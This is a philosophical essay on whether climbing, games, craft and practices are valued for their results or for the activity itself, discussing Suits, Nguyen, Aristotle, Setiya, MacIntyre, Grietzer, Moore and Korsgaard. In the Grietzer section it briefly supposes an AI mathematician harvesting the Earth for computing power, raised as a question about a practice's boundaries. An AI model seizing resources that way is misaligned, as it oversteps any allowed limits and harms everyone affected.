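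Nguyen thinks climbing grades did him good at first. He loved the feeling of moving well, and he would never have paid enough attention to his body to discover it if he hadn't kept trying harder routes to improve his grade. But after a couple of years he wanted the next grade so badly that his climbing got worse. His friend Sherwood, who would repeat a route until the movement felt beautiful, watched him flailing and told him to savour the movement, and over the next few months Nguyen did.

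Nguyen uses the term value capture for cases where people take their values from an outside source and let those values rule them unadapted. In philosophy, rankings of departments and journals drew him away from the large questions he had loved and towards small technical articles, and the work became joyless. A game ends, which gives the player a chance to ask whether it was worth it. A career offers fewer such chances, and people can ignore them even in games. In *The opacity of play*, he admits that he quit the computer game Civilization IV, cursed himself for the wasted hours and immediately started a new game.

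These are one person's recollections, and someone else might chase grades for years and love it. But they illustrate a risk in striving play. The goal is useful because it can keep the player from thinking about her purpose, but this also means she may not notice when the goal no longer serves that purpose.

### Why difficulty might be worth something

Suits thinks people play games to use abilities that ordinary life gives them no chance to use. A good golf swing, for example, is useful only in golf. This explains the appeal of golf, but it leaves open whether doing something difficult and pointless well has any value.

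Thomas Hurka, in *Games and the Good* (2006), argues that difficulty can help make an activity good. He compares achievement with knowledge. Our understanding of the world is better when one principle explains many facts, and an achievement is similarly better when one goal organises many smaller steps, each of which a person has to get right. Winning at chess has this structure, unlike picking up a pebble. Hurka adds that a player with the lusory attitude chooses the game partly because it is difficult, so she values it partly for the feature that makes it good.

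On this view, as Nguyen points out, games rank below work such as curing cancer, which is also difficult but produces a cure as well. Hurka accepts this and thinks games might take a central place only when people have solved their practical problems. Nguyen objects that Hurka has overlooked what is special about games, which is that people can design them to fit the player. A middling climber can find a route that demands all her ability, and feel her abilities just match it, on rock that an expert would use for warming up. Hurka could reply that this is a pleasant experience and a modest achievement, and that it should rank below a cure for cancer. It is harder for him to explain why some difficulties add no value. Boxing gloves would make the ridge harder and force the climber to plan every hold, but few climbers would think they improved the climb.

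Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product, which the person brings about competently and not by luck. A process is difficult if it takes enough intense effort. Such effort is valuable because it exercises the will and the power of reasoning, which she counts among the capacities that make us human.

Nguyen describes a climber whose reaction is hard to explain on this account. At the Buttermilks, a group of boulders in California, Nguyen watched a stranger try the same move for about three hours and finally get it, screaming, with a bleeding finger. When Nguyen congratulated him, he shook his head and said it had been ugly. He rested for twenty minutes, did it again with apparent ease, and came back grinning. If effort gives an achievement its value, the first ascent should have pleased him more. Bradford could say that the second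 also drew on the three hours of effort before it. That would explain why the second was no worse than the first, but not why the climber so much preferred it. Both ascents ended on top of the same boulder, so the result can't explain his preference either.

A theory of achievement also needs an account of how much success matters. In 1985 Voytek Kurtyka and Robert Schauer climbed the 2,500-metre Shining Wall on Gasherbrum IV, in the Karakoram. A storm trapped them for two days about 100 metres below the summit, without food or water. They never reached the top and barely managed to get down, yet many mountaineers count the climb among the greatest of the century. Someone who explains its value as an achievement can say that they did get up the wall, but this means choosing the goal after the event. A striving player can keep the summit as the goal, because they adopted it for the sake of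 trying to reach it. But Kurtyka regretted not reaching the summit for years, so the result mattered to him as well.

### Play without a goal

A child who piles up blocks and knocks them over is playing, but not playing a game in Suits's sense, because he has no set goal and so there are no efficient means to forbid. Nguyen accepts that the definition leaves out make-believe, and also storytelling games such as *Fiasco*, in which he might have his character, a hapless con man, confess to a stranger in a bar because it makes a better story. Suits distinguished play from games. In *Words on Play* (1977), he defined play as taking a resource that normally serves a useful end and temporarily giving it to activities one values for themselves. By this definition, a child who makes mashed potato into a castle instead of eating it is playing, while a footballer who takes part only for the wages is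 in a game but not playing.

Michael Ridge, another philosopher Nguyen replied to, defines playful activity as unscripted activity for the fun of it. He thinks fun moves people to experiment when they are safe. A child at play chooses his next step based on what has just happened. If his tower leans, for example, he might try to make it lean further. The child has many small aims, but he drops each one as soon as something better turns up.

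Free play is harder to restate as an end state than a game is, because a game at least gives its players an end state to aim at while it lasts. When a child plays with blocks, they start and finish on the floor, just as they would if he had spent the afternoon staring at them. Having had fun could be called his goal, and it may be why he plays, but it doesn't help him choose which block to pick up. His father can help by bringing more blocks and keeping the dog out, but not by building the tower for him.

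The line between free play and games isn't fixed. Camp notes that children often start with loose play in a sandbox and end up with something like a game, and that they may put as much energy into arguing about the rules as into playing. These children were playing before they had a goal, and they invented the goal to improve the play.

### Suits's Utopia

Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a world in which people can have every result without effort. Machines controlled by thought supply all goods, nobody lacks love or approval, and there is nothing left to discover. After a long spell of idleness, John Striver decides to build a house, although he could have one immediately by wishing for it. William Seeker wants to work out a scientific truth that the computers already hold. Suits says that both are playing games, because they turn down the efficient means for the sake of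 the activity. Striver may saw the same planks as a carpenter who needs the money, but his work is a game because he leaves a machine unused so that he can do it.

Suits concludes that only game playing would remain if nobody needed anything, and that it is therefore the ideal of existence. Like Nozick's case against the experience machine, this is an argument by elimination, but Suits considers too few candidates. He argues that art, for instance, would disappear because it depends on human troubles for its subject. The child with the blocks and friends out for a walk don't need troubles, however, so people in Utopia would still do things other than play games for their own sake.

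The Grasshopper also worries about a vision in which the Strivers and Seekers decide that life isn't worth living if it is only a game. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that science needs doing again, and eventually they outlaw the machines. The story proves nothing about people, but it describes a real possibility. A carpenter may love carpentry the way people love Korsgaard's luxurious instruments, for its own sake but only on condition that somebody needs the house. In Utopia nobody would need it, so he might stop loving the work.

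John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) treats Suits's Utopia as a serious proposal for a world in which machines do most of the work. He favours what he calls a virtual utopia, where people give their time to games and other pursuits they know to be unnecessary, whether or not these take place inside a computer. He argues that such a life would still contain real friendships, skills and emotions. This is a good answer to someone who fears that life in Utopia would be fake, but it offers less to the carpenter, who already believed his skill was real and wanted someone to need it.

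Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) removes more of the need for effort than Suits did, by supposing that people could also alter their own bodies and minds at will. Nobody would have to exercise to be fit, practise to be skilled or climb a mountain to feel as if they had. Bostrom thinks artificial purposes, which are goals that people take up in order to have something to pursue, are among the things that could still fill a life. People can make reaching such a goal by their own efforts part of the goal, as Jones did with avoiding B, and then no machine can reach it for them.

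A climber can easily abandon a goal she invented for herself when the ridge gets cold. Bostrom also considers purposes that come from other people and from shared traditions. If a friend wants her to carry his late father's ashes to the summit herself, sending them up by helicopter wouldn't fulfill his wish, and because the wish is his, she can't release herself from the task by losing interest in it.

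## Craft and other practices whose aims develop in the doing

Craft is harder than golf to classify as a goal about results or a goal about process. A golfer has no use for a ball in a hole, but a carpenter usually wants the table he makes, perhaps to eat at or to sell. He may also want to make it himself, and to make it well, for no further reason. He cares about both the table and the making, each partly because of the other.

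### Seeing, building and acting

Aristotle, in *Metaphysics* IX.6, separates activities that are complete at every moment from processes that are complete only when they end. His test is whether someone who is doing a thing has, at the same time, already done it. Someone who is seeing has seen, and someone who is living well has lived well. But someone building a house hasn't yet built it, and someone learning a thing hasn't yet learnt it. Aristotle calls seeing an actuality and building a movement, and says every movement is incomplete. Scholars have argued a good deal about this passage. It may not belong in the *Metaphysics*, and Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, says it doesn't.

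A woman who spends ten minutes looking at the sea has what she wants from the first moment. Once she turns away, a description of the world will include her looking only if it mentions the past. So activities that pass Aristotle's test are natural to value for the process and awkward to restate as end states.

Aristotle lists walking as a movement, which is puzzling because someone who is walking has already walked. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, follows the scholar Aryeh Kosman in taking Aristotle to mean walking from one place to another. If that is right, the test sorts descriptions of what people do, and the same behaviour can fit two descriptions. A climber on a ridge can be described as climbing, which she has already done, or as climbing to the summit, which she has not. The test doesn't show which of these she values.

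Aristotle draws a different distinction in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, between making and doing. Making has an end other than itself, as shipbuilding has a ship, whereas in doing, acting well is itself the end. He counts craft as a capacity for making. He observes that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who can't help it, while someone who does wrong on purpose is worse than someone who does it by accident. In Book II he says that a craft's products need only have the right qualities, but a just act must also come from a person who knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and has a settled character.

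By this account the carpenter's end is a sound table, so he should not mind if someone delivers an equally good one instead. That is sometimes true of some carpenters. But people often make and do at the same time. Suppose a carpenter plans to mend his neighbour's fence because he promised to. The mending is finished when the fence stands, and anyone could do it. If a stranger mends the fence first, the neighbour has his fence, but the carpenter has lost the chance to keep his promise by mending it. Something similar may be true when he builds a table for himself, even though he has made no promise.

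### The table and the making of it

The sociologist Richard Sennett, in *The Craftsman* (2008), describes craftsmanship as the desire to do a job well for its own sake. The craftsman values the work itself, but whether he has done it well depends partly on what he makes. A carpenter whose table falls apart at the joints hasn't done the job well, however absorbed he was.

In *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968), David Pye, a furniture designer who also turned wooden bowls, contrasts the workmanship of risk with the workmanship of certainty. In the workmanship of risk, the quality of the result depends on the maker's judgement, dexterity and care as he works, so he can spoil it at any moment. In the workmanship of certainty, the quality is fixed before production starts, as in a fully automatic factory. Writing with a pen is workmanship of risk, and printing is workmanship of certainty.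 Typing falls in between, because a typist can spoil the page in many ways but can't make an N look like a U.

A carpenter sawing a dovetail joint by hand has to watch the blade against a pencil line and adjust each stroke according to the last. If the grain of the wood changes direction, he changes the angle of his chisel. The customer's drawing shows none of this. Pye says design is what words and drawings can convey for practical purposes, and workmanship is what they can't. A customer who orders from a drawing therefore specifies an end state and leaves the workmanship to the maker.

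Pye values such work largely for its results, and his case for it doesn't rest on the maker's enjoyment. He especially values the small variations in surface that people can see close up and that cheap mass production seldom achieves. A factory that learned to copy those surfaces would address much of his concern, but it wouldn't satisfy a carpenter who wanted to cut the joints himself.

Some invented figures show how the two concerns can combine in one person:

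| Option | Value to the carpenter |
|---|---|
| He spends a week cutting practice joints and burns them | 1 |
| A sound table arrives from a factory | 6 |
| The factory table arrives, and he cuts practice joints for a week | 7 |
| He spends the week making an equally sound table | 10 |

A value on tables alone can't explain these figures, because he ends up with an equally sound table in three of the four cases and values them differently. Adding a separate value for joinery doesn't help, because he gets a week of joinery and a sound table both when he makes the table and when he has the factory table and the practice joints. He values making the table more because the joinery produced the table. A friend who wrote down his wishes as "a table, and some joinery" would leave out that connection, and might give him the factory table and practice joints, which he values at 7, thinking this was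 the option he values at 10.

### Finishing

Unlike the person looking at the sea, the carpenter also faces the difficulty that he has to stop if he succeeds. Setiya calls an activity telic, from the Greek word for an end, if it aims at a final state in which it is finished. Walking home, proving a theorem and writing an essay are telic. Going for a walk, spending time with friends and studying philosophy are atelic, because a person can stop doing them but can't complete them. Squaring the circle is telic even though nobody can do it, since the definition concerns what an activity aims at, not whether anyone achieves it.

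Setiya uses the distinction to explain why success can feel empty. At twenty, the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once, and realized he wouldn't. Setiya also imagines a scientist who thinks discovery is worthwhile in itself. She solves one problem after another and begins to wonder what it all amounts to. Neither doubts that the work is valuable. Setiya thinks the trouble is that they engage with what they value by trying to complete it, and completing a project removes it from their lives. He compares this to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye. Living forever wouldn't help, because it would only give them more projects to finish.

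His remedy is to care more about atelic activities, including those people engage in through their projects. Someone who studies Aristotle in order to write an essay could instead write the essay in order to study Aristotle, an activity that finishing the essay doesn't complete.

Completing a project ends the pursuit, but not everything the pursuit leads to. A finished table may stay in a kitchen for forty years. Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day* (2021), adds that completed projects can enable people to choose better aims and equip them to pursue those aims. A carpenter's first table may teach him how oak moves in damp weather, and he uses that knowledge in every later one. Setiya could accept all this and still say that the carpenter has nothing left to do on the first table. But that is a loss only to someone who wanted to be making it, not to a customer who was just waiting for it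 to be finished.

Reversing the order of reasons, so that the product is made for the sake of the work, also has a limit. A carpenter who made tables only in order to be at work could take each one apart in the evening and start again, as Penelope in the *Odyssey* unpicks her shroud each night because she has promised to choose a suitor when it is finished. Most carpenters would hate this, including those who love the work, because the work they love is making something that will last. The atelic activity they value, carpentry, includes caring whether the telic one, making a particular table, succeeds, much as a striving player has to want to win.

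A common objection to Setiya is that atelic activities are mostly made up of telic ones. A joiner works by cutting joints and planing boards, and each of these tasks has an end. Setiya raises this point himself, saying that we can't just do philosophy without reading a book, working through a problem or writing a paper, and that even a stroll consists of putting one foot in front of the other. He suggests, with much self-doubt, that in the ideal life we could treat telic activities purely as means, but he thinks human beings can't escape telic activities.

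The objection shows that the atelic description gives little guidance by itself. A carpenter can't work out which board to pick up from "do some joinery" but can from "make a table for six". The objection doesn't show that atelic activities are really telic, since a long conversation can go on after any of its sentences ends.

Kauppinen objects more strongly that atelic activities get their worth from telic ones. He argues that a philosopher can't throw herself into a problem while believing that it makes no difference whether she solves it. He also imagines an accountant who does complex mathematics in order to swindle pensioners, and who would get little consolation from attending to the mathematics. But that aim is harmful as well as worthless, so the harm may explain our reaction. A crossword is a fairer test. The answers are on a back page, and nothing depends on whether one more person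 works them out, yet a solver can spend a worthwhile hour trying hard to finish it. Setiya also doesn't ask anyone to be indifferent to results, since he grants that telic ends may have value of their own.

Kauppinen describes another kind of aim, which belongs to activities he calls weakly atelic. A canal stays dug once someone has dug it, but a country has to be governed continually. Good government is more than any one act of governing, and rulers can do better or worse at it, but it exists only as long as they keep it up. Friendship is similar, as is keeping a style of music alive. Many craftsmen have an aim like this alongside the objects they make. A thatcher may want a roof to keep out the rain for thirty years, and also want there to be good thatching in his county. The roof is an end state, but good thatching in the county isn't, because it would no longer exist if everyone had finished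 thatching.

### Goods that a beginner cannot see

Someone who wants to keep a craft going needs to know what is good about it, and beginners usually don't. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), imagines an intelligent seven-year-old who loves sweets but doesn't want to learn chess. An adult offers the child fifty cents' worth of sweets for a weekly game and the same again for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as the child plays only for the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually find reasons to play in chess itself, in its particular kinds of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. A child who plays for those reasons would defeat himself, not the adult, by cheating.

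Sweets are external to chess, because there are other ways to get them. MacIntyre calls a good internal to a practice if people can describe it only in terms of that practice, or others like it, and can recognise it only through the experience of taking part. A practice, in his sense, is a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Architecture and farming are practices, but laying bricks and planting turnips are not. When people try to meet the standards of a practice, they also extend their idea of what it is for, so no practice has a goal fixed for all time. In MacIntyre's example of portrait painting, medieval icon painters weren't trying to produce a likeness, but later painters were. He thinks Rembrandt combined the two by making the naturalistic portrait into a new kind of icon. Nobody could have conceived of this earlier, so an icon painter who wrote down the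 aim of painting in 1200 would have left it out.

MacIntyre's requirement of experience seems too strict for some goods. Many people who have never painted can see that a Rembrandt is a great picture. The requirement is more plausible for goods that lie in the doing, such as seeing a combination six moves deep in chess, which an onlooker may not even notice. His example of portrait painting includes goods of both kinds, since he counts the excellence of the pictures, the excellence of the act of painting and the life of a painter.

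Talbot Brewer's *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009) makes this growth in understanding the defining feature of a class of activities. As Tamar Schapiro explains in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brewer opposes what he calls the world-making conception of agency, on which every action gets its point from the state of affairs it is meant to bring about. His counterexamples are "dialectical activities" such as friendship, conversation, philosophy and art. A person can't fully grasp the value of such an activity at the outset, but a vague sense of it draws her in. Taking part makes that value clearer, which helps her do the activity better. Brewer found the model in early Christian writers such as Gregory of Nyssa, who saw the longing for God as a longing to understand something that always exceeds our understanding.

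Suppose a woman on a train starts talking to a stranger to pass the time, and two hours later they are discussing how each of them nursed a dying parent. She couldn't have named this as her goal when she sat down. She could have said that she wanted a good conversation, whatever that turned out to be, but that wouldn't have helped her decide what to say next. Brewer is right that nobody can fully state such an end at the start.

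An aim can develop in the doing and still be an end state. A novelist may find out what her book is about only by writing it, and rewrite the opening when she does. Her aim has developed, but she may care only about the finished book and be delighted if it came to her complete in a dream. People can also value a process without their aims developing. Cordner (2014), in *Dialectical Activity, Ritual, and Value*, argues that Brewer's account can't do justice to ritual, which affirms and deepens people's presence to the world and to each other. A family that says the same grace every evening may value saying it without understanding it any better than they did ten years ago. So we can't infer that someone values the process because her aims develop, or vice versa.

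According to Brewer (2011), in *Talbot Brewer Responds*, the goal of theoretical reflection is an active understanding of the world and our place in it, not knowledge of propositions, which can be trivial even in large quantities. Understanding, which Aristotle listed alongside seeing, is an activity that needs someone to do it, whereas propositions can sit in a library with no one there.

Brewer also claims that a desire to philosophise is a felt attraction to philosophy and its ideals, which a person expresses by philosophising, and not a desire to bring anything about. Schapiro doubts that this leaves room for acting on a desire at all. If her love of philosophy makes her want to write a paper, she fulfils that desire by writing it, and she can fail to. She thinks the paper can partly realise an ideal that no paper fully realises. This seems right for craft too. A carpenter may not be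 able to say what good joinery ultimately is, but he can say that this drawer should slide without sticking, and he needs aims that specific to work.

### Promoting mathematics by doing it well

In *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Peli Grietzer argues against separating a practice's limited aims from the ideal they serve. A defender of results might hope to do this with a list of valuable achievements and a causal theory of how to get more of them. Grietzer asks what values AI systems should have, but he begins with human practices, an idea he takes from MacIntyre. He thinks mathematicians, artists and friends deliberate without strictly dividing means from ends, and he summarises this as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician following the formula tries to bring about more good mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person tries to spread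 kindness by kind means. As a reader of the essay pointed out, if x is optimisation, the formula becomes an instruction to optimise optimisation optimally, so it is only as informative as x is.

Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's article *What is good mathematics?* (2007). Tao lists many qualities that make mathematics good, such as elegance, rigour and clear exposition, then argues that the best work is also part of a larger story. His case study is Szemerédi's theorem of 1975, the result that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Hillel Furstenberg soon found a second proof by quite different methods, and in 2004 Ben Green and Tao used the theorem to show that the prime numbers contain such sequences too. Tao notes that work good in one way tends to lead to work good in others,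 and that mathematicians sometimes sense that a result is "on to something".

Grietzer allows that one could split this account into a utility function over mathematical achievements and an empirical theory of how some achievements cause others, but he calls the result artificial and misleading. A small model shows how easy the split can be. Suppose the full value V of a piece of work is its own merit m plus half the full value of the work it leads to. Paper A leads to paper B, which leads to paper C, and their merits are 2, 3 and 4. Then

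V(C) = 4

V(B) = 3 + ½ × 4 = 5

V(A) = 2 + ½ × 5 = 4.5.

Here the value of each paper depends on the value of its successors, much as Tao describes. But we can also write the value of A as 2 + ½ × 3 + ¼ × 4, which is 4.5 again. The merits in this sum are a utility function, and the knowledge that A led to B and B to C is a causal theory. If the merits are fixed, separating the utility function from the causal theory loses nothing.

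In practice, the merits change. Tao says that what counts as good mathematics depends on the state of the field, and that mathematicians should keep revising and debating it. Paper C may show that the elegance people admired in B was irrelevant. One could let the merits depend on the whole history of mathematics, but then nobody could fill in the figures for A until that history had happened. The split would still exist, but a mathematician choosing what to work on couldn't use it.

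Grietzer also thinks the split gets the reasons wrong. When something people value as a whole turns out to produce other things they value, he concludes that they were right to care about it, whereas consequentialists tend to conclude that it was only a means to those other things. Someone who defends quantum physics by mentioning its technological applications, for example, doesn't usually mean that the applications are its only value. But the fact that good mathematics leads to more good mathematics is equally compatible with both conclusions.

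The split between a work's merits and what it leads to might fail in a case where nothing follows. Suppose the last mathematician has time to prove one more theorem and knows that nobody will ever read it. She can choose between two that are equally elegant, clear and difficult. One would open up a new field if anyone were left to explore it, and the other is a dead end. The split ranks them equally, because neither will lead to anything. If she prefers the promising one, as many mathematicians probably would, the split has left out part of what she values. Its defender can count promise as a merit, and the split then gives the right answer. But promise is a tendency to cause further good work, so one of the merits now contains the causal relations that the split was meant to keep separate.

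Grietzer's notes concede as much. He accepts that a utility function can represent any policy, and says that the ones which represent practices look unnatural because their concepts mix actions with outcomes. He even proposes one, for qualities such as honesty and kindness. If x(a) measures how honest an action a is, and X(a) is the total honesty to be expected from the agent's later actions, then the value of a is

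f(x(a)) + g(X(a)),

where both functions have upper limits and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f can't exceed 10 and g can't exceed 3. Telling the plain truth might score 9 + 1 = 10. A slightly tactful version that makes honesty much easier later might score 8.5 + 2.5 = 11, so the agent prefers it. A flat lie scores at most 1 + 3 = 4, however much honesty it would secure. The function yields the choices that the formula recommends, at least in such cases, so "artificial" can't mean "impossible".

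The limits on the function matter because people who care about the right thing can still have reason to cheat. MacIntyre's child cheats because he wants sweets. Grietzer cites Liam Kofi Bright's paper *On Fraud* for the point that scientists who wanted only to spread the truth would also have reason to cheat, whenever they felt sure of a conclusion and could win others over faster with invented data. They would then be promoting science by unscientific means. Grietzer thinks science works better when people have to influence it by contributing good work, because the practice can then select among their contributions and doesn't depend on any one person's theory of where it should go.

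A more sophisticated consequentialist could agree, and follow the formula as the best way to maximise good science or philosophy in the long run. Grietzer replies that such totals have no clear meaning outside the practice. If Aristotle's work is among the greatest in philosophy, should we fill the universe with copies of classical Greece so that it is written again and again? Should the copies count for less because they repeat each other? He thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers, and that a philosopher trying to write a good book never has to ask them. Although the philosopher can avoid them, people who fund practices face smaller versions. A foundation may have to choose between funding one large school of joinery and two small ones that develop separately, and practising joinery well won't settle that choice.

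The formula also requires a way to tell which activities belong to the practice. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI mathematician would be doing mathematics if it harvested the Earth for computing power. He calls these questions complex but not nonsensical, and suggests that coaching, fund-raising and maintenance are supporting practices with their own standards. Kindness and honesty are meant to govern how practitioners of all these practices treat everyone else.

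He gives one example in which doing good mathematics conflicts with promoting it. A billionaire offers a hundred billion dollars to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, will do some long division by hand. Lurie should surely do it. But if we applied the function for honesty to mathematics, the long division would score about as badly as the lie, and he would have to refuse. That limit seems right for honesty but absurd here, probably because a lie wrongs the person who believes it, while long division wrongs nobody.

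## Whether an activity needs a result to justify it

Lurie's long division is easy to justify because it would pay for a great deal of mathematics, but the mathematics itself is harder to justify. Some of it helps engineers build bridges, which help people get to work. If each of these things were worth having only because of the next one, nobody could say what any of them was for.

Near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on without limit and our desire would be empty. So we must want some things for their own sake. Hannah Arendt had a similar worry about craftsmen who judge everything by its usefulness. She wrote in 1958 that "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness", a passage Sylvan quotes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*.

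The argument proves that each chain of reasons has to stop somewhere if the person's desires are to have a point. It doesn't prove that all the chains stop at the same place, just as every road can end somewhere without all roads ending in one town. Reasons that run in a circle still need a stopping place. A woman might say that she walks to keep fit and wants to be fit so that she can walk. She probably likes walking, but if she cared about neither for its own sake, she could give up both and miss nothing.

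A chain of reasons can end in an activity as well as a product. Aristotle counts some activities as ends, and the philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes activity, adventure and experiences of achievement as well as health, knowledge and peace. So a climber whose final reason is "I just want to climb it" has not made an error in reasoning. She may have stopped too early, like a miser who says he wants money for its own sake. But showing that would take an argument about climbing itself, because any further result she gave as a reason would also have to be worth wanting.

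### Taking the climb by itself

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining that it exists "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would be good. Moore thought hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, fails this test. A hedonist has to prefer a world containing nothing but pleasure to a world with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, and Moore found this absurd.

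If we apply the test to a climb by imagining it alone in the universe, we exclude later benefits such as fitness and stories to tell at parties. That is useful, but the test excludes too much. A painting that existed alone would have no painter, so it couldn't be an original. Likewise, a climb that existed alone couldn't be one the climber had dreamed of since childhood.

Moore also held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody sees it, and that bare consciousness has little value either, but that seeing the object has a great deal. The carpenter's figures fit this pattern, since making the table himself was worth 3 more to him than a factory table and a week of practice joints combined.

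The principle that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts explains why supplying the parts of a climb separately doesn't replace the climb. A helicopter could put the climber on the summit and a pill could give her the satisfied evening, but she could still reasonably complain that she hadn't been given a climb. However, the principle allows for the extra value without explaining where it comes from, and a person could defend almost any preference by assigning a suitable value to the whole.

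### Value that depends on something outside the climb

Moore thought that whatever is good as an end must be good because of its internal properties. Korsgaard's two distinctions allow things to be good as ends because of something else. A contributor to Michael Pakaluk's *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), an online discussion of her paper, pointed out that her distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic is about the value things have, while the one between final and instrumental is about people's attitudes to them.

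Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, fixes this by drawing both contrasts twice, once for the value things have and once for the way we value them. Penicillin, for example, had instrumental value before anyone knew what it could do. Langton also describes a case that Korsgaard's choice between ends and means leaves out. A man who values his wedding ring because of his marriage values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects. Similarly, a woman may walk up a hill because her parents met there, without caring much about the walk itself or trying to achieve anything.

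Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that Korsgaard's argument for separating final from intrinsic value confuses two ways in which value can depend on something. Whether a chess move is legal depends on the position and the conventions of chess, but a player explaining why it is legal cites the position. Similarly, a climb may have value only because somebody cares about climbing, but a climber explaining what is good about it describes the ridge, not her desire. The two philosophers' better evidence for the separation comes from cases where the feature people cite is itself a relation, as when they value a wilderness because nobody has touched it.

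Kagan (1998) suggests in *Rethinking intrinsic value* that even a thing's usefulness can contribute to the value it has for its own sake. His best-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen is no longer needed, but Kagan thinks the world would be poorer if someone destroyed it.

If these philosophers are right, a climb can have final value that depends on the mountain being real. Suppose a climber learns that her ridge was a concrete replica. Her moves and feelings were the same as they would have been on rock, yet she may think the day was worth less. It doesn't follow that she was using the climb as a means to touch a real mountain, just as a collector who values a painting because Vermeer painted it isn't using it as a means to that fact. One could count the rock as part of the climb, which would make the value intrinsic, but her reasons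 would be the same. Similarly, someone who refuses Nozick's experience machine can value her life for its own sake, and value it partly because it is real.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the standard examples fail. If the pen has final value, that is because it was useful, and it was useful because what it brought about had value. Its value therefore comes from the value of something else, which final value isn't supposed to do. He thinks the same of Princess Diana's dress, which would not have its value if she had been a villain. Tucker concludes that these things have sentimental value, which is value for particular people and not a kind of final value.

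Tucker's argument works for climbs that get their value from something else, such as repeating a route because a hero made it. It doesn't work for a climb that needs a real mountain, because being real is just a fact about the rock, not a further good that gives the climb its value. Tucker admits that his argument may not apply to an untouched forest, and a first ascent is similar because it requires a summit nobody has reached. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that a condition of a thing's goodness need not itself be good. For example, the centuries when nobody had reached the summit weren't valuable, even though the first ascent depended on them.

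A follower of Moore could reply that the value belongs to the fact that she climbed a real mountain, and that the mountain is part of that fact. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reverses the explanation, since if it is good that a wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. Even if the reply is correct, it doesn't make the climb an end state. "She climbed the ridge herself" is a fact about a history, and someone who thinks only facts have value can still value it.

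Tucker also assumes that final value is impartial, so that a thing with final value makes the world better and not just someone's life. Korsgaard (2025), in *Natural History of the Good Selections*, argues that everything good must be good for someone. The climber doesn't need to settle whether final value is impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of health, which might be good for a villain for its own sake, even if it doesn't make the world better. A climb could be good for the climber in the same way.

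### Ends that are also means

John Dewey thought that philosophers drew the line between means and ends too sharply. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he says that people set up targets to make their shooting more effective and significant, rather than shooting because targets exist. The target organises the activity, and hitting it prepares the shooters for whatever they do next. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argues that nobody can judge an end sensibly without looking at what it takes to reach it. He illustrates this with Charles Lamb's story of people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down more houses to get more pork.

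The story doesn't abolish the distinction between ends and means, because pork can be worth eating for its own sake and still not be worth burning down a house. But Dewey noticed a problem with tables of values, which assign a number to each end as if the person knew it beforehand. A climber may find out how much a summit is worth to her only when she sees how difficult and dangerous the ridge is.

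*On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt 2009) argues that means and ends give value to each other. On the familiar view, a means gets its value from an end outside it. Frankfurt adds that final ends are useful because they make worthwhile activity possible, and someone without them would have nothing worthwhile to do. MacIver (2025) summarizes this as the view that we adopt final ends to avoid being bored.

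Langton quotes letters that give some idea of a life without goals valued for the process. In the 1790s Maria von Herbert, a student of Immanuel Kant's work who had lost the man she loved, wrote to Kant that nothing attracted her and that boredom made her life intolerable. She had given up the sciences and the arts because she saw no need to know them for herself and didn't think she had the genius to extend them. Langton reads the letters as a description of depression, so a better theory of goals might not have helped von Herbert.

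Frankfurt's argument looks circular, since an end gives a person something worthwhile to do only if she already values it for more than its usefulness. Nguyen's striving players can adopt a goal for an evening for the sake of pursuing it, but few people can take up and put down a life's work in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an evil demon who threatens to make you suffer unless you value him for his own sake. The threat gives you a reason to value him, although nothing about him is good. Similarly, if Maria would be happier loving botany, she has a reason to try to love it, but that isn't a reason to think botany worth loving.

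Schmidtz (2008) argues that it can be rational to adopt an end in order to have something to pursue. Suppose a school-leaver wants a career to devote herself to, but doesn't yet know which. She can't devote herself to "some career or other", so she spends a month in a hospital and a month in a boatyard, and finds that she cares about boats. She went looking because she needed an end, but she stayed because of what she sees in boats. Her choice has the good result of giving her something to do, but she isn't thinking about that result when she planes a hull.

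### Enjoyment, fitness and stories

Several readers of *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete* thought that people climb for the enjoyment. One said that "play with this toy" is only a rough version of "do things I enjoy", and that if he thought about it he might realise he hadn't enjoyed playing with a teddy bear for years. That would be a good reason to stop, but it shows only that enjoyment is a condition of his playing. He could still value playing for its own sake as long as it is fun. Korsgaard warns that people who confuse her two distinctions will treat anything that is good because it is pleasant as a mere means to pleasure.

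A person can aim at happiness in a broader sense without treating everything else as a means to it. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* points out that particular ends can be parts of happiness and therefore final ends. A symphony's slow movement is part of the symphony, not a means to it, and a day on a mountain ridge can likewise be part of a happy life.

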